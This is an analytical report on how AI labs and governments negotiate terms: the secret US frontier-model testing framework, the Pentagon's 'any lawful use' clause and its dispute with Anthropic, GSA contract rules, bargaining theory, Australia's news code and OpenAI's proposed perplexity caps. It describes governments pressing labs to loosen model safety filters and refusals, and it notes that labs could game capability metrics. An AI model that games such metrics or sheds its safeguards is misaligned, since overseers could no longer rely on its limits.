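Britain and the United States also dropped "safety" from the names of their testing bodies within a few months of each other. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, on the day the government announced its memorandum with Anthropic, and the United States renamed its own that June. Neither needed to copy the other, since both governments had begun to give more priority to growth and national security.

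### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to write a general framework for testing the most capable models. The framework would let developers give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, and that Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser.

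Lawyers and officials disagreed about how new the voluntary framework was. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes it as a continuation of the 2023 commitments, now aimed at cybersecurity and national security. Officials contrasted it with Biden's policy, which they called top-down, and said that Trump worked "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Skadden's reading fits the texts better, because Biden's pledge and testing agreements were also voluntary, and the Commerce Department kept the testing agreements running.

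The White House showed companies a draft of its AI model evaluation framework on August 4 and decided not to publish it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the meeting, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were also unhappy. The administration finalized the framework in August but still hadn't released it by September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

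Labs can't prepare for a framework they haven't seen, and states and foreign governments can't copy it. The terms the participating labs accepted can therefore spread only if the White House takes them to others one at a time. The administration may have a security reason for keeping the framework secret, since a list of the attacks that testers try would help an attacker. That would justify hiding the tests, but not which models the framework covers or how long a review may take.

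The order says that the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it works as a licensing regime all the same, because the administration decides what standards a model must meet and when a company may release it. The events of that summer give the argument some support:

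- In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in effect, and then worked with the company on their security before they came back.
- The government then worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9.
- On July 21 Google said that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release.

This looks a little like a union striking one carmaker while the others watch. After June, no lab could be sure that a release without the government's approval would be allowed to stand, and a voluntary review is easy to accept when the alternative is an export ban. The comparison isn't exact. Anthropic wasn't a holdout, since it had been in a testing agreement for almost two years when the government stopped its models. And OpenAI had been showing models to the same office since 2024, so it might have cooperated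 in July regardless of what happened to Anthropic.

The companies also had leverage. They couldn't prevent the framework, but they got the draft's 90-day waiting period cut by two thirds before anyone signed. They were able to do this because the draft leaked to Politico in May, while the terms were still open. No outside readers have seen the final version.

### Who does the testing

The value of a testing agreement depends on the body that does the testing, and that body has been unstable, with three names in under three years. Chris Fall, its director in May 2026, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job.

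By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, revealed that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Officially, the center is still an independent division of the Commerce Department.

The change matters because labs that give unreleased models to government scientists expect a technical judgement and some discretion. If a White House office sees the results first, it could use them to delay one company's release or favour another's. Anthropic, which is in an open dispute with the Pentagon, has most reason to worry. The informal request to staff means that five labs could follow their memoranda to the letter and still end up sharing their models with a different part of the government from the one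 they had agreed to trust, though it doesn't prove that anybody has misused a result.

Renegotiating an agreement requires the lab's consent, but a change in who reads the reports doesn't. The labs may have negotiated a clause limiting who can see test results, as lawyers for a company sharing secrets normally would. If so, the first labs to get such a clause helped the others only if the others heard about it.

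## Military contracts and the "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose, even one the seller's own policy forbids. By May 2026 seven companies had accepted such terms for classified work, and Anthropic had refused them. The Pentagon was already demanding the clause before any of the seven accepted it, but the pattern otherwise looks like pattern bargaining.

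### From four prototypes to seven suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies promised to brief the department on their models, forecast risks and take part in simulated exercises. Some passages are the same in all four contracts and probably came from the department, since the companies signed in the same month.

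Of the four labs' models, only Anthropic's Claude was running on the military's classified systems in early 2026. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't see what the department asked Claude. The department had accepted the bans for more than a year, and one of its agencies had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

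In autumn 2025 the Department of War wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions in favour of "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this a general rule, ordering that every contract for AI services include any-lawful-use wording within 180 days, a deadline of July 8 (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

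xAI seems to have accepted first. While the department was still threatening Anthropic, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quoted an official as saying that one of the other three labs was content with "all lawful use" at any level of secrecy. Another source identified the lab as xAI. It had signed by early March, according to the AI commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

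The rest of February went quickly:

- **February 24.** Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.
- **February 26.** Anthropic refused.
- **February 27.** More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. That evening OpenAI reached its own agreement, after about two days of talks.

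Congress created the supply-chain risk label in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* notes that the government had previously reserved the label for Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE.

Google signed its agreement in the last week of April. On May 1 the department announced agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI, a smaller company that builds AI for classified work. These brought the number of companies with agreements to seven, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI.

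### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI has published the main passages of its contract, while the public knows about Google's only through press reports and statements from the company and its staff.

| | OpenAI (February 27, amended March 2) | Google (late April) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes" | "All lawful use" (press) |
| Who interprets the law | The Pentagon, though the contract lists laws it must follow | The Pentagon; Google can't veto a use, according to one of its researchers |
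| Who controls the safety filters | OpenAI | Google, but it adjusts them at the government's request (press) |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned where law or policy requires human control; no models on the devices themselves | Google says it opposes them without "appropriate human oversight" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Google says it opposes mass surveillance |
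| Intelligence agencies | The Pentagon's own, such as the NSA, need a new agreement | Not reported |

Google's two statements of principle came from a spokesperson, and critics told Axios that such commitments rest on wording that isn't legally binding (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the language in Google's deal "aspirational".

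The two contracts are most alike in who interprets the law. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the government applies. For example, OpenAI's models may not control autonomous weapons when "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the department writes its own policy, so if it decided that a weapon no longer needed human control, the ban might no longer cover that weapon.

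OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes don't loosen it. The published wording supports this a little for weapons, because it cites the department's directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but it gives no dates for the surveillance laws. According to thezvi, almost every lawyer who commented rejected OpenAI's reading.

The March amendment improved the surveillance terms, which now rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, even with data the government has bought. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, welcomed the change but imagined how an unscrupulous government lawyer might get around the new terms by arguing that tracking and monitoring mean watching someone over time. A single query asking who in Tulsa went to a mosque and booked a trip to New York would then not count as either. The word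 "intentionally" raises a similar problem. If a model turns up personal details about Americans during a broader task, the department could say it never intended to watch them.

OpenAI's safety filters are probably its best protection because they can block a forbidden request when it is made. A lawyer can complain only after the forbidden use has happened, and Tillipman explains that a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, where it can run and update the filters itself and check whether anyone violates its limits.

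However, the published wording doesn't settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. Hegseth's memo told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which could easily include filters. In two of the documents The Intercept obtained, the department asks OpenAI to minimise refusals. OpenAI and the department replied that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. If so, the department didn't get this term from OpenAI, but reportedly got something close to it from Google two months later.

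The Intercept also found a fully redacted section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amended contract and no similar section in the xAI and Google documents. This is weak evidence that xAI's and Google's terms are looser, because the government hasn't yet released the documents for their classified work.

### Did each deal loosen the next?

The terms did not loosen steadily from one deal to the next.

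| Agreement | Compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, before 2026 | Starting point: two written bans, which Anthropic couldn't enforce technically |
| xAI, by early March | Looser: no reported limits beyond the law |
| OpenAI, February 27 | Stricter: named laws, cloud only, OpenAI's own filters |
| OpenAI's amendment, March 2 | Stricter: covers purchased data and excludes the NSA |
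| Google, late April | Looser: filters change at the government's request |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection AI, May 1 | Unknown, apart from the phrase "lawful operational use" |

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim is half right. Anthropic's bans were firmer, because they applied whether or not a use was lawful. But the California court's order describes a version of Claude for national security users whose monitoring couldn't block anything. It only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. thezvi describes a much stronger system, with filters that could refuse requests and engineers who could watch them. The court's account is more reliable, since it rests on Anthropic's sworn evidence, which the government did not rebut.

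OpenAI wanted its agreement to become a template. If it had, Google would presumably have kept full control of its filters. The term that did spread, "any lawful use", came to both companies from Hegseth's memo and would have reached Google without OpenAI. The memo also explains the timing, since all seven companies signed before the July deadline.

Earlier signers may still have made the clause harder to refuse, which is a different kind of influence from supplying its wording.

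### One buyer and a penalty for refusing

Only the Pentagon buys AI for American military networks, so a lab that rejects its terms can't sell the same product to another buyer. But in February the department also depended on Anthropic, and a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

Other labs' signatures reduced the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised its concerns. This was partly a bluff, because none of the others had a model on classified networks yet and only xAI had reportedly accepted the clause. Officials said they were confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, but people close to the talks told Axios that this was far from certain. One person involved in the dispute admitted that the fight with Anthropic was a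 useful way to set the tone for the other negotiations.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have reasoned like a customer in the divide-and-conquer models. He told staff that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want." If the government can always get what it wants from somebody, a lab that refuses on principle loses the contract without preventing the use. OpenAI also believed antitrust law prevented it from comparing terms with Anthropic.

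Anthropic's prototype agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. Most of that loss would have come from Hegseth's order to contractors, which covered business that had nothing to do with the military. The judge called the order a secondary boycott, a tactic that US labour law generally forbids unions to use.

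But fear of that penalty can't explain every signature. xAI had reportedly accepted before Hegseth imposed it. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection AI signed after a judge in California had suspended most of it in March, and by then Anthropic was thriving. The Next Web put Anthropic's value at about $900 billion in May, up from $380 billion in February. The later signers could see that a company could refuse and survive, so they probably signed mainly for the business. Nvidia and Amazon also had less reason to object, because they mostly supply chips and computing power.

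Google had more reason to hesitate, because a staff revolt in 2018 had made it abandon Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and some of its executives shared Anthropic's concerns. By late April it could point out that OpenAI had signed while claiming the same red lines. Its spokesperson referred to a "private and public sector consensus" against mass surveillance and unsupervised weapons, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI's example changed Google's decision.

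Anthropic's refusal also improved OpenAI's terms. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. OpenAI then negotiated its March 2 amendment, which Tillipman attributes to this backlash, not to any legal review. According to thezvi, who relies partly on private sources, the department had insisted in its last talks with Anthropic on being able to analyse large amounts of data about Americans. If that's correct, the department gave OpenAI a limit within three days of refusing it to Anthropic.

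The department also kept negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the talks, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The arguments for and against the clause

The Pentagon's best argument is that debating individual uses with a supplier before or after an operation is unworkable. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. The limits were also vague, because American law has no standard definition of mass domestic surveillance. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier can decline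 the government's business but can't keep control over lawful military uses of a system that the military depends on.

These are good reasons to buy from another company, but weaker reasons to treat Anthropic as a saboteur. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned". The department also kept using Claude. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it in the war with Iran, including to identify targets.

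Anthropic defended the weapons ban because it thought Claude was too unreliable to choose and kill targets without a person involved. It wanted the surveillance ban because it considered the law outdated, since legislators wrote it before AI could assemble scattered records into a picture of somebody's life. According to Carson, intelligence agencies can already legally search commercially purchased data about Americans. An "any lawful use" clause permits these searches, which AI makes far more powerful.

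Hegseth objected that no company should hold "veto power" over the military. But Anthropic's veto covered only its own product, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, though that offer was less useful while no other supplier was ready.

OpenAI said it signed mainly because it thought the military needed strong AI models and hoped a deal would calm the dispute. It told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. It also argued that filters, cloud deployment and engineers with security clearance protect people better than a usage policy does. The court's description of Claude's weak monitoring partly supports this argument, but the protection depends on the department respecting the filters. Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

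Some critics think contracts are the wrong place to settle these questions. Tillipman calls the practice "regulation by contract". A contract binds only those who sign it, the public rarely sees it, and the parties can change it in a weekend, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did. Her criticism also applies to Anthropic's approach. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's bans, they would have restricted Claude but not xAI's Grok.

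Congress could set the same limit for every supplier. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" that would give a person at least five seconds to consider a strike. In late April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing any such law.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could punish a company for refusing an any-lawful-use clause, not whether it could demand one. Anthropic accepts that the department can choose its suppliers.

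In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the sanctions in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, denied it a fair process and misused the 2010 law. She was unimpressed by the evidence, which consisted mainly of a four-page memo that Michael had dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision it was supposed to justify.

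The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to pause the designation. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled against Anthropic two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk the law covers, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

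The two rulings don't conflict because they concern different orders. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but it may not make contractors drop Anthropic altogether. Other agencies may not enforce Trump's ban.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the government.

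If the September ruling survives, the Pentagon will have a precedent to cite when the next lab asks for limits. That lab could lose its military business, including work through contractors, though not its other customers. For a company that sells mainly to the military, that loss would be almost as bad as the full boycott.

### The clause in civilian purchasing

The government also tried to extend the clause to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, published a draft on March 6, a week after OpenAI's deal. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the seller's "discretionary policies".

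As written, the draft gave civilian agencies more than the Pentagon had got from OpenAI, which kept control of its filters. But sellers didn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the ban on refusals seems to have targeted usage policies and added filters more than refusals that a model had learned in training. An agency and a seller could also agree on different licence terms for a particular order, so a seller with enough bargaining power could negotiate the clause away.

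In June, GSA narrowed the proposed licence to cover only the work described in each contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, a law firm's comparison of the drafts. The new draft dropped the phrase "any lawful Government purpose" and the rule that agencies could buy only American AI, although sellers still had to show that no foreign government controlled their models. Venable's list of the government's rights under the narrower licence doesn't include a ban on refusals, so GSA probably dropped that too. The licence remained irrevocable. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in August but asked for more changes.

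The final version took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or issues a formal rule. Officials may add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to include the clause in its main government-wide purchasing schedule on November 6. The formal rule will need another round of public comment, and GSA hasn't set a date for it.

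Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the any-lawful-purpose licence did not return. The government can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the seller had fixed a problem. Sellers also have seven days to report any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. This is almost the reverse of the Pentagon's approach, since it allows for the possibility that the buyer wants to keep the guardrails. The clause still overrides a seller's terms of service wherever the two conflict.

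Civilian agencies may have needed the clause less, since few of them would want a model to help choose targets. But the procedure probably mattered too. GSA published its drafts and took comments from the whole industry, including more than 75 over the summer, so every company could see the terms before accepting them and object at the same time as its rivals. The Pentagon negotiated privately with one lab after another, and each lab had to guess what the others would accept.

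## Who should sign first

In a series of deals like the Pentagon's, the best first signer depends on who is choosing. A union or government that wants one standard needs a first signer whose terms others will accept. The first signer wants a good deal for itself, and later parties want a strong first signer who can win terms they couldn't win alone.

### When going first pays

*Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) models a central party that signs contracts with two others in turn and can't reopen the first contract. The two others differ only in bargaining strength, defined as their chance of making the take-it-or-leave-it offer.

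Suppose that each contract is worth 100, and that the strong party makes the offer 80% of the time in its talks, while the weak party makes the offer 20% of the time in its own. Each contract is worth 20 more to its holder if the other party signs too. A safety rule can work this way, because a lab gives up less by following it when a rival does too.

If the strong party goes first, the central party expects to get 96 from the weak party afterwards, which is 80% of 120. If the first talks failed, it would expect only 80. So when the strong party makes the offer, it has to leave the central party with a total of only 80. When the central party makes the offer, it takes the full 120 and expects another 96 later. Its average total is 107. If the weak party goes first, the same calculation gives the central party an average of 119.

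| Effect of the other party's signature | Who goes first | Central party gets | Strong party gets | Weak party gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 to each contract | Strong | 107 | 109 | 24 |
| Adds 20 to each contract | Weak | 119 | 96 | 25 |
| Takes 20 from each contract | Strong | 93 | 51 | 16 |
| Takes 20 from each contract | Weak | 81 | 64 | 15 |

A party benefits from signing first when the contracts make each other more valuable, because it can charge the central party for the value its signature adds to the next contract. When the contracts reduce each other's value, it does better by signing later. This may be true for newspapers, since a licence that sends a chatbot's readers to one newspaper is worth less if the chatbot also links to its rival. In both cases, the central party and the strong party prefer opposite signing orders.

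In the full model, the size of each deal can vary, so the order of negotiation also changes the total value. The total is largest when the stronger party goes first, because the first two negotiators ignore what the third party will get, and a weaker third party gets less. When each contract makes the other more valuable, though, the central party often starts with the weaker party and takes a bigger share of a smaller total.

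Sellers who all offer the same thing have another reason to sign early. *Cooperative Wi-Fi Deployment* (2016) models a mobile operator that bargains in turn with the owners of venues where it could install Wi-Fi. If the venues are identical, an owner never does worse by bargaining earlier. The operator stops once it has enough venues, and the remaining owners get nothing. When the venues differ, bargaining earlier can be worse, so the owner of a specialist archive may do well to wait.

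None of these models includes a template, since each party bargains for its own terms. Without one, a strong first signer can harm the parties that sign later. *Break-up fees and bargaining power in sequential contracting* (Marx and Shaffer, 2010) finds that when a buyer negotiates with two sellers in turn, the stronger the first seller is, the less the second earns. *Rent shifting and the order of negotiations* (Marx and Shaffer, 2007) finds that a buyer who needs both sellers prefers to start with the weaker one.

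The usual argument for having the strongest party sign first, that everyone else then gets its terms, holds only if something makes the central party repeat those terms in later agreements. The United Auto Workers could start with a strong carmaker because the union could strike any rival that refused to match the terms.

### Australia's bargaining code

Australian publishers had a legal threat to help them bargain, but nothing extended one publisher's terms to the others. In 2020 the country's competition regulator drafted the News Media Bargaining Code to make Google and Facebook pay for news. If the government designated a platform, the platform would have to bargain with every eligible publisher. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. Parliament passed the law on February 25, 2021, after the biggest publishers had already signed with Google.

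| When | Google | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2021 | Seven mostly small outlets, including Crikey and The Conversation | No deals |
| Mid-February | Seven West Media, Nine and News Corp | No deals; blocked all news in Australia |
| Late February and March | Guardian Australia | Seven West Media, News Corp and a few small publishers |
| Later | The public broadcasters ABC and SBS; many regional papers | ABC, Nine and many regional papers; refused SBS and The Conversation |

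Google's first deals were close to a trial with small outlets. It paid them for articles in a new product, News Showcase, rather than for links in its search results, which it strongly objected to paying for. The big publishers then accepted payment through Showcase too. The small outlets didn't hold down the price, since the press reported that Seven's and Nine's deals were worth more than A$30 million a year each. They probably didn't set the form of payment either, because Google had already launched Showcase in Germany and Brazil. But while Parliament was still debating the law, their signatures helped Google show that its preferred form was workable.

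Two days before the law passed, the government softened it to end Facebook's news blackout. The Treasurer now had to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it, so each deal weakened the threat of designation that protected publishers who hadn't signed. This resembles the divide-and-conquer models, except that nobody needed to plan it. Facebook could refuse SBS and The Conversation because it had already paid most of the large companies, and the government did not designate it. Public funding can't explain why Facebook refused SBS, because it signed a deal with the ABC, also a public broadcaster.

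Publishers that signed later also got money. A 2022 Treasury review counted more than 30 agreements, and the ABC used its payments to hire more than 50 journalists outside the big cities. Outsiders can't tell whether the later deals were worse, because the contracts are confidential.

In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, which the press valued at about A$70 million a year. The strong early signers lost their payments too. Nine announced up to 200 job cuts that June and partly blamed Meta's decision. The government could have designated Meta under its bargaining law, but Meta had already dropped news in Canada rather than pay under a similar law. In December 2024 the government instead proposed a charge that large platforms would face whether or not they carried news, and that they could reduce by paying publishers.

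The Australian deals are weaker evidence about signing order than they look, because the early and late signers were different kinds of companies and all the deals were made under pressure from the same law. They do show that a strong publisher can get a good price without securing lasting benefits for others, or even for itself.

### The careful lab and the easy one

A careful lab is a good choice to write a safety standard because it has usually thought about dangers that others haven't. Once it follows a rule, its rivals also can't easily call the rule impossible, as Anthropic's 2023 safety policy showed for published safety frameworks. But it shouldn't be the only signer, because commitments that rivals don't share can put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause because labs without such a promise could overtake it, and it was sanctioned for its refusal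 at the Pentagon.

A stubborn party can also end up helping others at its own expense. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player who has a single reputation with two opponents, since giving in to either shows both that it can be made to concede. The central player never does better than it would in two unconnected disputes. The opponent with the strongest reputation for never giving in can do worse, and the weaker opponent can do better. If the central player faces its opponents one after the other, the prospect of the second dispute can force it to give in immediately in the first.

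The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic loosely fits this model, since OpenAI got better terms after Anthropic refused. But in the model, nobody can punish a holdout as Hegseth punished Anthropic, and the public backlash is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's gains.

The opposite approach is to begin with the party that has least to lose. Münster and Reisinger cite two negotiation experts who advise leaders to "get the easy parties on board first" when each agreement makes the next more attractive. Münster and Reisinger's own results mostly support this advice for the central party. But an easy signer has little reason to read the terms critically, as xAI's early acceptance of the any-lawful-use clause suggests. Starting with an easy signer therefore helps bad standards spread as well as good ones.

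A small trial, by contrast, may go unnoticed, as Kazakhstan's bond clause did before Mexico adopted one. A trial can show whether a term works, but somebody prominent probably has to adopt it afterwards for it to spread.

### Signing together

If a group signs together, nobody has to go first. Danish publishers formed a collective body, DPCMO, in 2021 to negotiate with technology companies for nearly all of the country's press. It licenses the rights that a 2019 European directive gave publishers over the online use of their articles. It reached agreements with Google and Microsoft over search results in 2023 and has threatened to sue OpenAI. A platform can't play Danish newspapers off against one another if they all sell through one body. But the strongest newspapers may earn less this way than they would alone, and a company like News Corp would have little reason to join.

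Australia's regional papers also negotiated as a group. The competition regulator allowed Country Press Australia, whose members publish about 160 newspapers, to bargain jointly with Google and Facebook, and they got deals with both. They needed permission because competitors who agree on a price, or agree to refuse a customer, normally break competition law. American law exempts trade unions from this rule but not publishers. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have given news publishers a temporary exemption, but Congress has considered versions of it for years without passing one.

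American publishers can still use a collective licence if they design it carefully. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule that the blanket licences songwriters sell through a collecting society were automatically illegal. The licences gave buyers something no single songwriter could offer, and songwriters could still license their songs separately. The same argument might protect a licence covering thousands of local papers, as long as each paper can still make its own deal.

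AI labs have a harder time acting together against a government buyer. According to thezvi, OpenAI and Anthropic never discussed the Pentagon's terms with each other because OpenAI was worried about antitrust. OpenAI then signed a contract that, by the same account, included much or all of the specific language Anthropic had rejected. Altman later said of Anthropic's offer, "I don't know the details of what they received."

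The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* argues that OpenAI and Google should have drawn the same red lines alongside Anthropic. That would have left only xAI, and The Decoder doubts that its models were good enough to replace the others. This is sound bargaining advice, because the Pentagon would have struggled to replace three labs at once.

A joint refusal over surveillance would still have carried a real legal risk. In 1983 about a hundred Washington lawyers who defended poor clients refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They said better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott. In 1978 it had also rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A refusal over surveillance would not have been about price, so a court might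 have been more lenient, but OpenAI's lawyers could hardly have been sure of that during two days of talks.

The labs had safer options. American law lets competitors lobby together, so they could have jointly asked Congress for limits on military AI. Each could also have published its own red lines before negotiating, as Anthropic in effect did. OpenAI published its main terms only after signing, too late to help Anthropic negotiate.

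Buyers can use publication too. Münster and Reisinger point out that the European Commission had to negotiate separately with each maker of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, because joint talks with competitors would have been illegal. The Commission kept the terms confidential but announced how many doses it had bought after each deal, starting with 300 million from AstraZeneca in August. Makers that negotiated later could see how much it had already bought without asking a rival.

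### A limit that no lab has adopted

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable AI models may become. Nobody had adopted them by December 4, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, criticised the proposal.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, disclosed OpenAI's internal scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that gives three correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the inverse of their geometric mean. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

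Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the measure into a proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

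In the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Anthropic did so within a week, and Kaplan (2026) said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind". Labs rarely say so plainly that they are following another lab, so this is unusually good evidence that OpenAI's first move changed what another lab did.

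Only the disclosure spread, though, not the limit. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself. It misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could game it, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI's figures support him. Mowshowitz points out that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later training improved the models enormously. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have restrained very little of that progress.

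Scores from different labs are also hard to compare because their models split text into different pieces, called tokens. Suppose two models each give the same passage a total probability of 1 in 4,096. If one splits the passage into six tokens, its typical probability per token is 1/4 and its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into four, those figures are 1/8 and 8. The second model looks much worse, though both predicted the passage equally well. Scoring per character would fix this, but labs would still have to agree on a test text that no model had trained on.

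These objections came early enough that labs can still replace perplexity or combine it with other tests. That would be harder after several labs had planned their training around a number. The executives who first saw the 2026 White House accord at a lunch had much less opportunity to object.

No single lab should adopt the limit first. A lab that caps itself alone loses ground to its rivals, so it will probably choose a cap that it doesn't expect to reach soon. The leading labs would do better to adopt it at the same time, but antitrust law targets private agreements among competitors to hold back their products. According to Kaplan, Pachocki's idea is for each lab to adopt the common limits individually. Separate public pledges are legally safer than a contract, and a law setting the limit would remove the antitrust problem.

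### Choosing a first signer

| Situation | Who should go first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A union wants one standard and can hurt any company that refuses | A strong company that can afford the terms | The others have to match it |
| A voluntary safety standard costs each lab less when its rivals follow it | A lab that finds the terms easy, using a text that stricter labs have already criticised | Each signature makes the next one cheaper, but an easy signer won't fix weak wording |
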